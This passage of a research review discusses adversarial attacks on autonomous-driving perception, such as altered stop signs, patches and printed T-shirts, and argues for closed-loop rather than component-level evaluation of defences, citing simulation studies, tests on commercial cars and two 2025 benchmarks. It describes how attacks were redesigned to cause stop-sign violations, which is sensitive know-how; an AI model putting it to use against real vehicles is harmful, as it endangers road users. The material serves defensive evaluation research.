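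Those three attacks would help little in ranking defences on this car, because the undefended car already stopped under two of them. A defence that blocked both completely would get the same system-level score as no defence.

Wang, Luo and colleagues used real footage to make the detections more realistic. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In the simulator, they then randomly deleted detections to match those rates. The car used Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, and reported no violations.

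The most successful attack, RP2 on the older detector YOLOv2, had an average per-frame success rate of 71.2%, but the detector would have failed in most of those frames without the attack. The rate is an unweighted average over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 did not detect the unaltered sign either. Averaging the paper's results for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a failure rate of about 66%. For YOLOv5, the corresponding figures are 41% with the attack and 26% without. A defence can't recover detections that the detector would not have made anyway, so a fair test needs the results for the unaltered sign at each distance.

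Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the car. A sign looks small for most of the approach and large only briefly, so when training the patch they sampled sizes s with probability proportional to 1/s². They also left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time or would not yet have seen the sign. The remaining distances are the critical range. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks, and all figures are percentages. A dash marks a speed that they left out because the car did not reliably stop even without an attack.

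| Attack and detector | Average success, all distances | Success in critical range | Violations, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2, original | 71.2 | 33.1 | 0 | – | – |
| RP2, YOLOv2, new sizes only | 74.2 | 54.7 | 90 | – | – |
| RP2, YOLOv2, both changes | 87.8 | 84.6 | 100 | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3, original | 53.3 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3, both changes | 70.4 | 65.6 | 40 | 100 | – |
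| FTE, YOLOv5, original | 41.0 | 26.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, both changes | 62.3 | 57.4 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The 10% in the last row needed an extra term that made the patch smoother.

Changing only the sizes raised RP2's average success rate by three percentage points and its violation rate from 0% to 90%. At 25 mph, the original RP2 and the redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv3 had nearly the same average success rate, 71.2% and 70.4%, but the original RP2 never made the car run the stop sign, while the FTE attack did in four runs out of ten. Success in the critical range is a better but imperfect guide to violations. The redesigned FTE attack succeeded more often in that range than RP2 with the new sizes, yet caused fewer violations at 25 mph.

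Results for defences also need to be broken down by distance. Suppose an attack hides a sign completely from 45 metres inwards, and a defence restores detection only between 35 and 45 metres. The average over the nine ranges improves by 22 points. At 35 mph, a car has to start braking hard about 20 metres before the line, so it first drives about 15 metres, or 19 frames, without detecting the sign. Apollo's tracker would have dropped the sign by then, but the 40-frame tracker would still have it, so the same defence could fail completely in one car and be sufficient in another.

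The zero violation rates for the original attacks are only limited evidence that those attacks fail in general. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Deleting frames independently within each distance range also ignores the clustering of real misses, which could help the attacker. When Wang, Luo and colleagues changed the car's settings, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker and 50% with Autoware's if the car braked gently (3.4 m/s²), but in none with either tracker if it braked hard (6 m/s²). Stopping gently from that speed takes about 36 metres. At that distance the detector finds even an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

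Speed mattered just as much in their tests with pedestrians. A published attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt caused collisions in 7% of runs at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph, averaged over three detectors. A redesigned version raised the average collision rate over all speeds from 47% to 82%. These results show that tracking does not make such attacks harmless.

They did not test any defences. They say that measuring how existing defences change these system-level results should come before inventing new ones.

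### Signs that commercial cars remember

Both simulated studies used research software, which may differ a lot from the software in cars people buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States, without revealing which ones. They used public networks to design altered stop signs and 25 mph signs, then showed the signs to the cars, whose software they could not inspect.

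Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public network and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred between academic networks. The copied attacks did about as well as the originals or better on the original target networks, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the low rate. However, some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, including one whose original paper reported a transfer rate below 20%.

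Wang, Xie and colleagues think that one major reason is a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has passed the sign, whereas an ordinary tracker typically discards them within three seconds. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign only has to succeed once.

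A simple calculation with independent moments shows how far apart these are. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n moments,

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ, and chance of creating one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 10 and p = 10%, the attack almost never hides a sign but creates a false one in 65% of approaches. With p = 80%, it hides the sign in 11% of approaches and creates a false one in almost all of them. Wang, Xie and colleagues developed measures of attack success that account for the memory. By these measures, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

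For a car with this memory, defending against false signs matters a great deal, but defending against hidden signs may add little. A defence that occasionally creates false signs could make the car less safe, even if it improves average detection. Hingun and colleagues' adversarially trained DINO detector may have learned to treat patches as signs, so it would need testing for false signs.

The low success rate may have causes other than the memory. The cars' networks may differ from the public networks on which the researchers designed the attacks, and an attacker who could query the car or copy its network might do better. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, also without access to its network. The two results are compatible, since the later study also found attacks that worked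 reliably on particular cars. Together they suggest that a result for one car model is weak evidence about another.

### Delay as distance

A defence can also make a car less safe when nobody is attacking it, by delaying its reaction. The extra distance is

d = v · t,

where v is the speed and t the added delay. At 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, a filter that takes 20 milliseconds costs 0.6 metres. The diffusion model that Chen and colleagues tested takes one to two seconds per picture, which costs 30 to 60 metres. From that speed, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, so the total rises to between 105 and 135 metres. Among the patch defences in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet would cost about two metres and PAD nearly a kilometre. These times depend on the hardware, but faster hardware is unlikely to rescue PAD.

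Lower speeds don't remove the problem. In tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the YOLOv5 detector found an unaltered sign in about 89% of frames at 25 to 30 metres and in about half at 30 to 35 metres. A car travelling at 35 mph needs 20 metres to brake hard, so if it first recognises the sign at 30 metres, it has about 0.6 seconds before it must start braking. A one-second purification step would probably make it run the sign even without an attack.

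A slow defence can also reduce the number of frames the car processes each second. A tracker that drops an object after ten missed frames takes half a second to do so at 20 frames a second, but ten seconds at one frame a second. At 30 m/s, the car would keep reacting to the outdated track for 300 metres. Developers could process several frames in parallel to keep the frame rate up, but each result would still arrive late. They could also set the tracker's limit in seconds, but it would then have far fewer frames to decide from. A component-level score includes none of these effects.

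### Two simulation benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2025 offer both component-level and closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One of them, *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 70 test items based on sources that include the standard ISO 34504 and the Chinese and European car-assessment programmes, C-NCAP and E-NCAP. The items cover ordinary driving functions, such as reacting when another vehicle cuts in or a pedestrian suddenly crosses. The researchers themselves added the attacks, which include small digital changes, patches, camouflage on vehicles, and backdoors planted by altering training data. They also added 20 kinds of natural disturbance, such as snow and sensor noise.

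The experiments use eight of the items, with ten variations of each. A YOLOv5 detector's AP for cars, averaged over the eight, was 0.90 without an attack, 0.53 under PGD and 0.34 under FGSM. The paper's printed averages for the attacks are slightly lower than its individual scores give. PGD lowered AP less than FGSM did, so its settings were probably weak. An adversarial patch lowered AP to 0.72.

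For the closed-loop tests, Li, Wang and colleagues scored four complete driving systems with

driving score = R · P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ nⱼ),

where R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ counts each kind of violation and cⱼ is its weight. The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A system that completes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. LMDrive, a system based on a vision-language model, had the highest average and no violations, but it completed only 2% of the route in two of the eight items. Anyone using such a score to compare defences would need to see collisions and route completion separately.

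The benchmark includes attack scores only for perception networks. Its scores for the four driving systems cover only the ordinary items, without attacks, and none of its results include a defence. The platform could presumably run an attack and a defence in a closed loop, but the published results do not show which defence would keep the car safest.

The companion benchmark, SSAD, has the same gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, tested image attacks on object detectors and, separately, tested driving systems against hostile vehicles. The detector tests included random patches, a useful control that many patch studies lack. On one simulated map, a random patch lowered YOLOv5's AP for cars from 99.8% to 24.3%, and an adversarial patch lowered it to 16.5%. On another map, AP was 99.1% without a patch, 58.2%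 with a random one and 37.2% with an adversarial one. Much of the drop therefore came from covering part of the car with something unfamiliar, and a defence that copes with that would score well without resisting the adversarial pattern itself.

In the closed-loop tests, a learned policy controlled nearby vehicles and tried to cause a crash. The table shows, for two maps, the share of routes with a collision.

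| Driving system | Ordinary traffic, Town02 | Hostile traffic, Town02 | Ordinary traffic, Town05 | Hostile traffic, Town05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based autopilot | 1% | 17% | 0% | 21% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning (PPO) | 34% | 81% | 11% | 59% |

The text gives 56% instead of 59% for the last figure. These dangers are realistic, but they mainly test planning. Nobody altered the camera images, so a perception network more robust to adversarial examples would not necessarily lower these rates. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested no defences.

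### Objections to closed-loop tests

A simulator may get light, surfaces or camera noise wrong, and adversarial patterns can be sensitive to all of these. The traffic-sign tests by Hingun and colleagues showed how much lighting alone can matter. Shen and colleagues checked their simulator against 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign and found an average correlation of 0.75 between the simulated and real detection results. They consider this sufficient for evaluating such attacks. The result is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and some of the agreement may arise only because detection depends on distance both on the road and in the simulator. The check also covered only one attack, without a defence, and compared detections rather than whether the car stopped.

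Wang, Luo and colleagues' method avoids some of this problem by taking detection rates from real footage and simulating only the rest of the car. Recording the full sequence of detections and misses, instead of rates, would also preserve the clustering. The method would work for testing defences too, if the researchers ran each defence on the footage and designed new patches to attack that defence.

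Cost is a more practical objection. Shen and colleagues cite a price of about $250,000 for one suitable research vehicle, and testing attacks on real roads is dangerous. Simulation is much cheaper, but connecting a new defence to a driving system still takes considerable engineering. A common platform would spread that work over many groups, and PASS was an attempt to provide one. Researchers could also use component-level tests to eliminate weak defences before closed-loop testing, but they may eliminate the wrong ones if those tests don't cover the critical distances.

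The hardest objection to answer is that a closed-loop result applies only to the driving system tested. A different tracker or braking limit changed the violation rate for the same patch from 0% to 50%, and outsiders can't inspect the software in commercial cars. No single closed-loop score can therefore rank defences for all cars. A component-level score doesn't avoid this problem, because it leaves out the rest of the car and readers have to guess what the missing parts would do. Testers can at least run each defence with several trackers, speeds and braking limits and report whether the ranking stays the same. A stable ranking is probably informative about cars outside the test, but if the ranking changes, a manufacturer has to repeat the test with its own software.

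A closed-loop test also needs an attacker who knows about the whole system. The original stop-sign attacks caused no violations in the main test, but redesigned versions caused violations in most runs on the same car with the same detectors. A low violation rate under old attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. An attacker targeting a defended car would have to account for the defence, the tracker and the braking distance together, and none of these studies tested such an attack.
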